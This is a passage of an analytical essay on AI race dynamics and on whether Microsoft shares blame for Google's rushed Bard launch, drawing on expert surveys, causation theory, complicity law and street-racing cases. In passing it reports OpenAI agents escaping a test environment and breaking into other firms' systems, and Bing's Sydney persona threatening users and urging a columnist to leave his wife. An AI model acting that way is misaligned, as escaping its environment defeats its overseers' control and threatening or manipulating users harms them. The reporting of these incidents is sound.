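There is some evidence that experts think the pressure is serious but reducible. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasoning between rounds. Those who rated competitive dynamics, meaning races among developers or states that lead to unsafe releases, gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest of the 24 risks in the study. They estimated a 16.6% chance that, if nothing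 changed, it would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Their estimate fell to about 7% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

These are the opinions of specialists in AI risks, who do not have a record of accurate prediction and may be more worried than most experts. Still, ordinary precautions cut their estimate by more than half, which should not have happened if they thought the incentives determined the outcome.

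In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described the problem in similar terms. They signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter describing each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that pacing was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had made its systems safe enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging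 for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

The July article calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but firms in an assurance game would also say that they can't slow down alone, and they would also welcome a binding agreement. The games differ in what a company would do if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma it would take advantage of them, so an agreement would need penalties, whereas in an assurance game it would slow down too, so a reliable way to check on rivals might be enough.

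Altman's remark fits the assurance game slightly better, and so does the staff's fear of what rapid progress could do to everyone. But employees do not set their companies' pace, and executives can praise cooperation while planning to exploit it. The companies' actions are also ambiguous. OpenAI paused some of its model development after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. This shows that a leading lab can stop on its own for a while, at least after a serious incident. Companies have also slowed down when the government required it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls and that OpenAI delayed the full release of a model after officials assessed it.

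None of this shows which game Google was in when Microsoft launched the new Bing, more than three years earlier. The two firms may have had different payoffs. Google, as the market leader, had good reason to prefer that nobody release a chatbot, as in the assurance game. Microsoft had little to lose in search, so it may have been better off going fast whatever Google did, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

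If so, Google would have been careful had it expected Microsoft to be careful, but Microsoft would have raced either way. An observer might still have said that incentives caused the race, though those incentives would have come from Microsoft's side. This account fits what the two companies had at stake, but it leaves out OpenAI, whose release of ChatGPT may already have convinced Google that the careful period was over.

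### What "nobody chose it" can excuse

The structural claim is a partial excuse. No company should take the blame for the whole race just because it took part. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, it is also somewhat unfair to condemn one of them for not holding back on its own, since it would be worse off while its rivals carried on.

Holding back alone may still do some good. In the hostile version of the Armstrong model, if one of five teams drops out, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 75%. Everybody else benefits a lot from that reduction, even though it is a small improvement for the team that gives up the prize.

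The payoffs in these games also measure only what is good for the firm, so they leave out everyone else, including the swimmers in the quarry. The benefit to the firm explains why it goes fast, but most wrongdoing benefits the wrongdoer, and we don't usually accept that as an excuse. It is a better excuse when the firm would otherwise be ruined, but any profit in search was extra for Microsoft, which could have afforded to let Google keep its lead there for longer.

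The claim also doesn't excuse a company for making the race worse. Nobody organised the jumping at the quarry, but Ana still dared Ben. A company that changes what its rival expects, or makes caution more humiliating, has made its own contribution to the race, even though it did not invent the competition. The same is true of a quiet company whose launch leads a careful rival to race. Answering the structural objection would therefore show only that Microsoft and the quiet company can both share responsibility for what Google did, not that Microsoft is more to blame.

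Spreading responsibility too widely can also leave nobody responsible, a danger Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink". Their experts gave the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern them the main responsibility for dealing with nearly all the risks, despite the competitive pressure. The experts were judging who should act and who is able to, not who is to blame. But people who can and should act cannot excuse themselves by saying that the situation is nobody's fault.

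Some of the steps AI companies could take would require little sacrifice. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accident on either side would have been bad for both. An AI company can share its safety methods for the same reason, or support rules that would bind it along with its rivals. Even a company that had no choice about competing could have told a careful competitor that it did not want a race.

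## Whether Microsoft's launch made Google hurry

Premise 2 is that Google hurried because of what Microsoft did. Nadella's remark about dancing can only have influenced what Google did from the afternoon of 7 February 2023 onward.

### Before and after the remark

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By 22 December, Google's management was treating such chatbots as a "code red" threat to its search business, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), which cited the New York Times. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous teams in response. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reported that staff from several departments moved to new AI products ahead of a company conference expected in May.

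The effort grew in January. Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023) reported on 21 January that Google had asked its founders for help, although both had stepped back from the company in 2019. Employees were testing a chatbot called "Apprentice Bard", according to Wikipedia's *Bard (chatbot)*. At the start of February, Pichai promised investors a public release "very soon", according to *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). On 6 February, he announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023) that Google was opening Bard to trusted testers and would make it more widely available "in the coming weeks".

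So Google had built a chatbot, announced it and given a rough release date before Nadella made his remark about dancing. The best-known blunder of the period, Bard's factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, also came before the remark. It appeared in a promotional video released with the announcement on 6 February, although it did not become news until the 8th.

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. In April it announced the merger of its two leading AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. In May it began letting volunteers try AI-written answers in search, and it launched them more generally, as AI Overviews, in May 2024. Nadella's remark could have influenced any of these steps. But Google had already promised to release Bard, so the remark could at most have changed Bard's release date or the amount of testing.

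### Three sources of pressure

Google was reacting to ChatGPT, to the new Bing and perhaps to Nadella's words. The evidence is strongest for ChatGPT.

Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. It attributes Google's rush mainly to ChatGPT, after which the company's leaders became more willing to take risks. They decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". In a 2026 interview summarised by PPC Land (2026), Pichai similarly said that people had taken up AI faster than Google had expected, and he concluded that the company needed to reorganise.

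Microsoft also had some part in ChatGPT, because it had paid for much of OpenAI's work. But ChatGPT's success surprised both companies, according to The Decoder, so Microsoft can hardly have been counting on the product to alarm Google.

The new Bing also put pressure on Google, which could have felt it before the launch. The Information had reported in early January that Microsoft planned to put ChatGPT's technology into its search engine. So Google's announcement of Bard may have been partly a response to Microsoft, even though it came a day before the Bing event. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the speed of Microsoft's rollout still surprised Google.

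The best evidence that Bing mattered separately from ChatGPT came in April, when the New York Times reported that Samsung was considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones. Google stood to lose a contract worth $3 billion a year, and Fortune (2023) read the story as another sign of panic at Google. ChatGPT alone could not have caused this particular problem, because it was not a search engine that a phone maker could install in Google's place.

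There is very little evidence that Nadella's words affected Google. Their clearest effect was that journalists asked Pichai about them for the next two years.

### What Hinton and Pichai said

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is the best-known source for the view that Microsoft changed Google's behaviour. He resigned from Google in spring 2023, after a decade there, so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. He said that Google had been "very responsible to begin with" but "didn't have much choice" once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money and Microsoft had "decided to put it out there" (*Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out*, Irish Times, 2023).

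Hinton knew Google well and no longer worked there, but the same article describes his strong loyalty to the company, and his account is generous to it. He also mentions ChatGPT and Bing together, so it is hard to tell how much of the change he would attribute to each. In another interview that month, he said that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year. That would place the change around the end of 2022, which fits the launch of ChatGPT at least as well as that of Bing.

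According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton called the development of this technology "just inevitable" in a system of competing companies and countries, and he did not think Google had done anything wrong. If he is right, Microsoft may have affected when Google released a chatbot, but not whether it would. Even so, a company that has to compete has some choice about how long to test its product.

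Pichai has consistently denied that Google was dancing. At the end of March 2023 he suggested that Nadella had phrased the remark so that interviewers would ask about it, and he found it ironic that a company of Microsoft's size would call another a gorilla (Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023)). In June he said that Google was taking its time because people ask it questions such as how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old, and "There's no room to get that wrong" (Pastis (2023), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai*). In September he responded with a cricket saying, "let the bat do the talking" (OnMSFT's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s response to Satya Nadella’s ‘we made Google dance’* (2023)).

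He was still responding to the remark in May 2024, when he warned against "playing to someone else's dance music" (The American Bazaar, 2024). A year later, when an interviewer asked him about the heads of rival companies, he said that "only one of them has invited me to a dance" (Fortune, 2025).

These denials are weak evidence, since a chief executive is unlikely to admit that a rival's taunt made him rush. They also leave room for Google to have hurried. On Hard Fork, Pichai denied issuing a code red himself but accepted that others at Google had probably sent emails declaring one, and he said he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency". He could have been hurrying because of ChatGPT while ignoring Nadella.

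Google's conduct does support him in one area. It made AI answers generally available in search about a year after Microsoft did, even though Microsoft was targeting its search business. It also launched Bard with a small version of its technology, which Pichai compared to "a souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. He said Google was holding back stronger models until it could handle them safely, but in the same interview he said he expected to upgrade Bard within days.

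### Making something happen sooner

A common test of whether one thing caused another is to ask whether the second would have happened without the first. The test fails when there are two causes and either alone would have been enough, which philosophers call *overdetermination*. Suppose Ana and Cal simultaneously dare Ben to jump, and either dare would have been enough. Ben would have jumped without Ana's dare, and he would have jumped without Cal's, so the test implies that neither dare made him jump, which can't be right.

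Under a better test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough for the result. Ana's dare passes because the dare and Ben's wish to look brave were together enough to make him jump, and the wish alone would not have been. Microsoft therefore can't defend itself by saying that ChatGPT alone would have made Google hurry, if Bing would also have done so on its own.

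The order of the dares matters, though. If Ben has already left the ledge because of Cal's dare when Ana calls out, her dare has no effect, even though it would have worked if Cal had said nothing. This is *preemption*, and ChatGPT seems to have preempted Nadella's remark in this way, since Google had committed itself to releasing Bard before he spoke. But launching a product takes months, so later pressure can still speed up a launch that earlier pressure set in motion.

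In Google's case, then, it is more useful to ask how much sooner the release came because of Microsoft's launch. Making something happen sooner can matter a great deal. A murderer, for example, can't defend himself by saying that his victim would have died eventually.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that Google would have released its chatbot in September if nobody had pressed it, and that ChatGPT and Bing would have changed the date as follows:

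| Pressure on Google | Release date |
|---|---|
| Neither | September |
| Bing only | June |
| ChatGPT only | May |
| Both | March |

With both pressures, Google releases six months early. Without Bing, it would have released two months later, in May, so those two months depend on Bing. Without ChatGPT, it would have released three months later, in June, so those three depend on ChatGPT. The sixth month is overdetermined, because either pressure alone would have been enough to gain it.

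To divide all six months between ChatGPT and Bing, we can average the months each removes over the two orders in which they might have arrived. Economists call this average the Shapley value. ChatGPT removes four months if it comes first and three if it comes second, so its share is three and a half. Bing removes three months if it comes first and two if it comes second, so its share is two and a half. Because ChatGPT came first, one could also argue that Bing's share should be only the two months it removes when it comes second.

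Suppose Microsoft had launched the same Bing without mentioning Google, and Google had then released its chatbot one week later than it did. In that case, the taunt hurried Google by only a week, and the launch would have had almost the same effect without it. If the taunt makes Microsoft much more to blame, the reason must be mostly what Microsoft intended.

Nobody knows when Google would otherwise have released a chatbot. Pichai came closest to giving a date in October 2025, when he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He was talking about the time when ChatGPT came out, and Bard opened to the public less than four months later. Taken literally, his answer implies that Google released Bard at about the time it would have anyway, so Microsoft could hardly have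 hurried it. He was probably speaking loosely, though, because it is hard to believe that a company that had reassigned whole teams and called in its founders was not hurrying.

If Google originally meant to present its chatbot at the May conference, the public release came about two months earlier than planned. Bing may have been the reason, but so may ChatGPT, which was growing very quickly that winter. Google may also simply have finished the work early.

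Premise 2 therefore seems true in a modest form. ChatGPT had already made Google hurry, and the new Bing probably made it hurry more. Nadella's remark probably made no noticeable difference.

### What the haste cost

Premise 3 is that Google's hurry put other people at risk. Most of the evidence comes from inside Google.

Google asked employees to test Bard shortly before it opened to the public. One called it "a pathological liar", according to the Insurance Journal reprint. Another asked how to land a plane and regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. A third got answers about scuba diving that would probably have caused serious injury or death. In February an employee had written, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

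Google also relaxed its standards. It scores products to judge whether they are ready for release. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group that reviews products against Google's AI principles that child safety would still require 100%. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough. In March she overruled members of her own team who had concluded that Bard was not ready and could cause harm.

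Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought Google had done enough safety testing and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Microsoft can't be responsible for all of this. Gennai suggested the lower scores two months before the Bing launch. Google's ethics work had also been in trouble since the company pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021. Two employees said that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary. The decision to overrule the risk evaluation is the damage Microsoft is most likely to have helped cause, because it came in March, the month after the Bing launch. But before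 the launch, Google had already promised a release "in the coming weeks," which gave it a reason not to delay.

Microsoft's own chatbot was also going wrong. In mid-February testers found that long conversations with the new Bing could bring out a strange persona called Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot. It declared its love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and urged him to leave his wife. It threatened other users. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns. Mollman reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had acknowledged in an interview released on 10 February that Bing would probably make mistakes.

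Sydney is good evidence that Microsoft released Bing too early. But this shows Microsoft's haste, not Google's, so it can't justify the extra blame that premise 3 is meant to support. By mid-February, about a week after Nadella's remark, Microsoft had seen from Sydney how badly a new chatbot could behave with the public, and it knew that Google was about to release one.

Much of what went wrong in those months was only embarrassing. Google's market value fell after Bard's telescope error, but this hurt its shareholders, who are not the bystanders premise 3 is about. Waiting does not always prevent such mistakes either. Google waited until 2024 to launch AI Overviews, and within days users found it recommending glue as a pizza ingredient.

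Dangerous advice is more serious. Releasing a chatbot that may be wrong about diving or medicine puts people at risk even if nobody is hurt, and the Bloomberg investigation did not report any injuries from Bard. AI answers have done clearer damage to publishers. The marketing software company Ahrefs found that search results with an AI Overview got 58% fewer clicks by February 2026, according to PPC Land. But publishers lose readers whenever Google answers a question on its own page, however carefully it tested the answer, so haste made that loss come sooner but did not cause it.

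The most serious possible harm is that AI development as a whole sped up. The code red reportedly required Google to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users (The Decoder). Pichai later said he had set up and run weekly product reviews to speed up the company's decisions. The merged research group then built Gemini, the family of models that replaced Bard's. By December 2025, three years after OpenAI had made Google hurry, Gemini was doing so well that Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

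If advanced AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes, having even a few months less to make it safe could matter far more than anything Bard got wrong. One argument for releasing early, weak systems is that society gets time to adapt before stronger ones arrive. Pichai found this reasonable when he defended OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in an interview on the Hard Fork podcast. But the argument supports letting the public see existing technology more than it supports building the next model faster, and Google did both.

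So premise 3 is fairly secure if it means that Google exposed people to some avoidable risk. Whether that risk was grave depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks later AI systems will be and how much sooner they will arrive because of what happened in 2023. Microsoft would be responsible for only part of any such effect, because ChatGPT had already started Google's reorganisation.

### How the contest turned out

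Microsoft did not win many searchers from Google. In October 2023, eight months after the launch, Fortune (2023) called Bing "still a bit player". Google recovered from its early stumbles, and by May 2026 Gemini's regular users had more than doubled in a year, to 900 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in October that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. OpenAI had reported 1.2 billion weekly users a month earlier.

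Microsoft's consumer assistant, Copilot, had 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in *The Trials of Satya Nadella* (Dotan, 2026). Microsoft disputes that Copilot is failing and points to 15 million paid seats for the workplace version, which it says is far more than its rivals have disclosed for theirs.

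## Principal, instigator or participant: complicity and the street-racing cases

The new Bing probably made Google hurry, but Google's managers decided when to release Bard. Premise 4 begins with the claim that Microsoft is responsible for that decision as well as its own. Lawyers have long argued about when one person should be held responsible for what another freely did, and some of their cases concern drivers who raced each other on public roads. A criminal court decides whom to punish, which is a narrower question than who deserves blame. But judges have to give reasons, and many of their reasons in these cases are moral.

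### How lawyers sort the people behind a crime

The principal is whoever brings about the physical parts of a crime. Dyson explains in *Principals without Distinction* that two people who stab a victim at the same moment are joint principals if both wounds contribute to the death. If one of them only holds the victim still, he is an accessory, someone who assists or encourages another person's crime.

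A person can be a principal without going near the victim. If a mother plans a poisoning and gets a child who knows nothing about it to give the dose, she is the principal and the child is an *innocent agent*. Ana's case would be close to this if Ben could not see the water and she falsely told him it was clear.

Instigators and helpers are both accessories. Ana is an instigator when she dares Ben to jump, and a friend who gives him a leg up onto the ledge is a helper. Yeager writes in *Accomplices* that English and American law allows the same punishment for accessories as for principals. In his account, a typical accessory influences the principal without taking away the principal's responsibility, and intends the crime to succeed. The influence can be as slight as cheering, and a German court once convicted a man who had lent an attacker a smock to keep the victim's blood off his suit.

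Germany and Spain class instigators as principals, while England keeps them separate. Dyson thinks England is right, because an instigator may be the only significant cause of a crime or one of many, and may even make the crime less likely by instigating it badly. Nobody can prove what effect the instigator had on the principal's mind. The same difficulty arises with Google, which was under several kinds of pressure at once.

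### Why a free choice matters

If a man drops a knife in the street and a stranger picks it up and stabs someone, the stranger, not the man, caused the wound, even though it would not have happened without the knife. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned this common judgement into a rule. If one person creates a situation and another, not acting with the first, makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to exploit it, the first person has normally not caused the result.

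The rule does not apply if the second person's choice was not really free or informed. Hart and Honoré held that an instigator causes a crime only by using threats, lies or authority. A gunman who forces a bank clerk to open the safe has caused it to open, but a friend who suggests a robbery has not caused it.

The friend can still be guilty as an accessory. The legal scholar Glanville Williams pointed out that lawyers developed the idea of an accessory because instigators do not cause crimes in this sense. If they did, they would all be principals, and the second category would be unnecessary. So even if Google's intervening choice shows that Microsoft was not the principal in Google's conduct, Microsoft may still have played a part in it.

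Google's choice was certainly informed, since its own employees and reviewers had warned that Bard was not ready. The choice also looks free by Hart and Honoré's standard. Microsoft had no authority over Google, is not known to have lied to it, and threatened it only with competition.

Google took about a year longer than Microsoft to make AI answers generally available in search, which it could hardly have done if Hinton were literally right that it "didn't have much choice." If he were right, Google would be less to blame and Microsoft would be closer to a principal. The more Google's defenders stress its own careful decisions, the less they can say that Microsoft forced it to hurry.

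### Iago and Othello

An accessory can be morally worse than the principal, as Shakespeare's *Othello* shows. Iago falsely convinces Othello, his commander, that Othello's wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Othello is the principal and Iago the accessory, yet most audiences think Iago is the greater villain. In the abstract of *Criminal Law In "Othello"* (2011), the legal scholar Richard McAdams concludes that someone who encourages a crime can be "more monstrous" than the person who commits it. Williams also accepted that an instigator can be morally worse than the perpetrator, and Dyson suggests that Sherlock Holmes's enemy Professor Moriarty is worse than the pawns who do his bidding.

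McAdams argues that Iago stays away from the killing so that he will count only as an accessory. According to Dyson, by the middle of the sixteenth century English law treated someone who helped at the scene as a principal and someone who helped from a distance as an accessory. A court could not try an accessory until it had convicted the principal. Othello kills himself before anyone can try him, so under those rules no court could have tried Iago as an accessory to Desdemona's murder.

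Modern courts have found ways to hold an instigator like Iago more culpable than a killer like Othello. Yeager imagines that Othello's rage reduces his crime from murder to manslaughter, and describes four approaches that courts have taken to the instigator in such a case. Some would reduce Iago's crime to manslaughter too. Others would do so only if the rage partly justified the killing, rather than partly excusing it. A third group would convict Iago of murder and Othello of manslaughter. A fourth would convict Iago of attempted murder, since he tried to bring about a murder but the resulting crime was manslaughter.

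English law also allows an accessory to be guilty of a more serious crime than the principal if the accessory was more at fault, according to vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law*. In a standard example, a man hands his friend a gun and tells him to scare someone with it, saying it contains only blanks when he knows it is loaded. If the victim dies, the friend may be guilty of manslaughter and the man of murder. In *Oates v. State*, a Maryland court likewise held that two people convicted of the same killing need not be equally blameworthy.

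In these examples, though, the instigator is worse for reasons beyond the instigation itself. Iago lies, wants Desdemona dead, and stays calm while he manipulates a man who is losing control. If he had told Othello about a real affair, hoping to start a quarrel, he would still have instigated whatever followed, but few people would think him worse than a husband who responded by killing his wife.

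Microsoft has little in common with Iago. Nadella explained his strategy to newspapers, and there is no evidence that he wanted Google's users to get hurt. Google's managers had weeks to consider what to do and a team whose job was to warn them of the risks. Othello is a counterexample to one possible defence, that an instigator can never be more to blame than the principal, but it gives no reason to think that Microsoft was more to blame than Google.

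### Taking part and contributing

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz offers another way to hold people responsible for what others do. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many planes took part that the city would have burned just as badly without any one of them. Each airman could therefore say that he had made no difference. Kutz replies that each airman is still accountable for what the group did, because he had a *participatory intention*, meaning that he intended to do his part in something the group was doing together.

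An essay in the magazine *America* applies Kutz's ideas to Othello, Iago, Iago's wife Emilia and the citizens of Venice in Shakespeare's *Othello*. It concludes that people who act only indirectly can deserve a harsher response than the person who directly does the harm.

Kutz's principle would let us blame Microsoft without working out how many weeks Bing took off Bard's schedule, but it covers people who act together, and competitors usually don't. Two drivers who agree on a quarter-mile race share a project even though each wants to win. Microsoft and Google made no such agreement. Nadella invited Google to race, and Pichai spent two years publicly declining. American courts draw a similar line in price-fixing cases, as Yeager notes. Companies that copy each other's prices have not conspired unless they somehow communicated an intention to do it together.

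Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), grade people's involvement in a wrong. People who commit the wrong jointly rank highest, since what each of them does is part of the wrong itself. People who are complicit rank next, because they contribute to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who condone a wrong or associate with the wrongdoers but contribute nothing rank lowest. To be complicit, a person must do something that could have been essential to the wrong and be in a position to know this.

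Lepora and Goodin argue that blame for complicity depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible the person was for their own act, how much they contributed, and how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Roughly, the first three factors are multiplied together, and shared purpose is added to the product. If someone contributes half as much to the same wrong, that product falls by half, but the blame added for shared purpose stays the same.

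Microsoft's launch contributed to Google's haste, since Bing threatened Google's business in a way that ChatGPT did not. Nadella's taunt probably contributed almost nothing. Nearly all the blame that depends on Microsoft's contribution therefore comes from the launch, and a company that launched the same product without the taunt would have contributed about as much. The taunt could make a large difference to Microsoft's blame only as evidence of its purpose, and whether purpose should add to blame is disputed.

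### Drivers who hit nobody

Street racing is the closest legal analogy to the argument for greater blame. In these cases, the defendant is typically a driver who hit nobody but raced another driver who crashed. Prosecutors usually charge the defendant with involuntary manslaughter (causing a death unintentionally through reckless or unlawful conduct) or a similar crime.

One night in Pennsylvania, a driver called Root accepted another driver's challenge to race on a rural highway. They drove at 70 to 90 miles per hour in a 50 zone. As the road narrowed towards a bridge, the challenger pulled out to overtake, met a truck head-on and died. In *Commonwealth v. Root*, Chief Justice Jones (1961) reversed Root's manslaughter conviction. Root had driven recklessly, but he had not forced the other man to swerve. Jones contrasted this with an earlier race in which a driver cut sharply in front of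 his rival and sent the rival's car into a tree.

Jones also worried about how far responsibility might spread if criminal courts used the looser test of causation from civil law. Under that test, a man who illegally sold a cartridge to a boy was liable when the boy shot someone with it. If the victim had died, applying the same test in criminal court would have made the seller guilty of manslaughter.

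Justice Eagen disagreed. He thought the challenger's attempt to overtake was "a natural reaction to the stimulus of the situation", and that Root had helped to create the situation. If Root had refused the challenge, there would have been no race and no crash.

A Florida court sided with Jones in *Velazquez v. State* (1990), which Open Casebook's *The General Part* reproduces. Two men who had just met agreed to a quarter-mile race and finished it safely. Then one of them, Alvarez, who had been drinking, suddenly turned around and sped back towards the start at about 123 miles per hour. Velazquez followed. Neither could stop at the end of the road, and Alvarez flew over a canal and died. The court reversed Velazquez's conviction for vehicular homicide because Alvarez had, "in effect, killed himself". It quoted an Oregon judge who had written, in a similar case, that the issue "is not causation,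 it is responsibility". The judge accepted that the survivor had helped cause the death, but saw no point in convicting him when everyone had joined in knowingly and willingly.

Iowa's Supreme Court took the opposite view in *State v. McFadden* (1982). Sulgrove was weaving through traffic in Des Moines when he came up behind an acquaintance, McFadden, who pulled across to block him. They jockeyed for position, then drove side by side at 70 to 75 miles per hour, though nobody had proposed a race. Sulgrove lost control and hit an oncoming car, killing himself and a six-year-old passenger in the other car. Justice Allbee upheld McFadden's convictions for both deaths. He thought juries did not need Jones's stricter test, because the law already required the defendant to be reckless and the death to be foreseeable.

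McFadden also argued that Sulgrove was driving recklessly before they met and would have crashed anyway. Allbee answered that Sulgrove drove faster and more recklessly once he was competing with McFadden, and that there was enough evidence that he would not have crashed otherwise. Someone can therefore be responsible for making a reckless driver more reckless, but the prosecution still had to connect the increase to the crash. Google was likewise already hurrying because of ChatGPT before the Bing launch. The same case against Microsoft would require showing that Google would not have overruled its reviewers in March without the pressure from Bing, and the evidence doesn't establish that.

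### Racers and bystanders

Courts disagree about whether a surviving racer is guilty when another racer dies, but they are far more consistent when a bystander dies. In Maryland, Pineta and an acquaintance stopped their cars to talk, revved their engines and set off together at high speed. The acquaintance hit a car turning into a restaurant, killing both people in the car. In *Pineta v. State*, Judge Alpert (1993) upheld Pineta's manslaughter convictions. He held that anyone who races can be guilty of killing a third person, whichever car hits the victim. Pineta's lawyers cited *Root*, but Alpert replied that the person who died in that case had been racing.

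The Florida court that cleared Velazquez accepted the same distinction. It said Velazquez would have been guilty of aiding and abetting Alvarez if Alvarez had killed a passing motorist. The motorist would not have chosen the risk, so the main reason for clearing Velazquez would not have applied.

Some courts convict a surviving racer of causing the other racer's death. In another Maryland case, a raceway closed before Goldring and Hall could race each other, so they agreed to race on a country road. They marked out a quarter of a mile, appointed a flagman and attracted at least 50 spectators. Hall's car crashed, killing him and two bystanders. In *Goldring v. State*, Judge Salmon (1995) upheld Goldring's convictions for all three deaths because he was unwilling to say that Goldring's racing had caused the bystanders' deaths but not Hall's.

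Even so, the trial judge had punished Goldring less severely for Hall's death than for the bystanders' deaths. Goldring had to serve eighteen months for Hall, ten years for one bystander and five for the other. Hall's consent did not excuse Goldring, but it may have made the crime seem less serious.

This matters for Microsoft because the harms at Google fell on different groups. Shareholders who lost money over Bard's telescope error had invested in a company that chose to compete, so their position resembles Hall's. A person who asks Bard how to surface from a dive is more like the driver turning into the restaurant, and even the Florida court would hold the other racer responsible for harm to a bystander like that.

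The distinction is not always so clear. Someone who tries an experimental chatbot after reading a warning has accepted some risk, but people later harmed by more dangerous AI systems that arrived sooner because of the race would not have.

### The challenger and the one who accepts

If courts considered provoking a race worse than joining one, they would presumably treat the driver who issued the challenge more harshly. Two New York cases come closest to testing this.

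In *People v Hart* (2004), Hart, driving a Corvette, raced Vasipolli, driving a Lamborghini, along a suburban street. Vasipolli crossed into oncoming traffic and hit another car, killing himself and the other driver. The Appellate Division, Second Department, found that the jury could reasonably conclude that Hart had instigated the race, because Vasipolli's wife had been in the Lamborghini and testified about it. The court upheld Hart's convictions for both deaths.

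The judges cited Hart's instigation in explaining why he had caused Vasipolli's death, but they did not say that it made him worse than a driver who had accepted a challenge. For the other driver's death, they relied on Hart's having intentionally aided Vasipolli by racing. They could also have relied on the challenge itself, because New York's law on accomplices covers anyone who "solicits" or "importunes" another person to commit an offence.

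The case of Cory Gloe seems even closer to Microsoft's. In May 2014 Gloe and Tristan Reichle, both 17, were waiting next to each other at a traffic light in Farmingdale, on Long Island. Prosecutors said that Gloe goaded Reichle into a race. Less than a mile later Reichle lost control and hit an oncoming SUV. The crash killed him and his four passengers and badly injured the two people in the SUV. Gloe's car touched neither vehicle. The ABA Journal's *Teen driver faces manslaughter case after alleged drag race* (2015) reported that Gloe's lawyer denied there was good evidence of a race and blamed Reichle, who had been drinking.

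Gloe pleaded guilty in March 2016 to all 17 counts, including five of manslaughter, according to Newsday's *Cory Gloe pleads guilty in street-race crash that killed 5*. In May the judge sentenced him to six months in jail and five years of probation, meaning to get him "scared straight", in the judge's words (Newsday, 2016). Gloe then violated his probation by firing a shotgun outside his home, and the judge resentenced him to one and a third to four years in prison.

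Because Gloe pleaded guilty, no court had to decide whether goading someone is worse than racing him. The longer sentence followed the shotgun incident, so it is not evidence that the judge came to see goading as worse. Prosecutors blamed Gloe for goading Reichle, but Newsday reported that they also said Reichle would have had to "bear criminal liability" if he had lived.

Yeager discusses an earlier New York case, *People v. Abbott & Moon* (1981), in which Moon accepted Abbott's challenge and Abbott then hit a car, killing three people. An appeal court upheld Moon's conviction for criminally negligent homicide, on the ground that his conduct "made the race possible". So accepting a challenge can also make someone responsible for the challenger's driving. The cases compare as follows:

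| Case | Who proposed the race | Who died | Result for the driver who hit nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Root* (1961) | The driver who crashed | The driver who crashed | Conviction reversed |
| *Abbott & Moon* (1981) | The driver who crashed | Three people in another car | Conviction upheld |
| *McFadden* (1982) | Nobody | The driver who crashed and a child in another car | Convictions upheld |
| *Velazquez* (1990) | Both | The driver who crashed | Conviction reversed |
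| *Pineta* (1993) | Not established | Two people in another car | Convictions upheld |
| *Goldring* (1995) | Both | The driver who crashed and two bystanders | Convictions upheld |
| *Hart* (2004) | The driver who hit nobody | The driver who crashed and a driver in another car | Convictions upheld |
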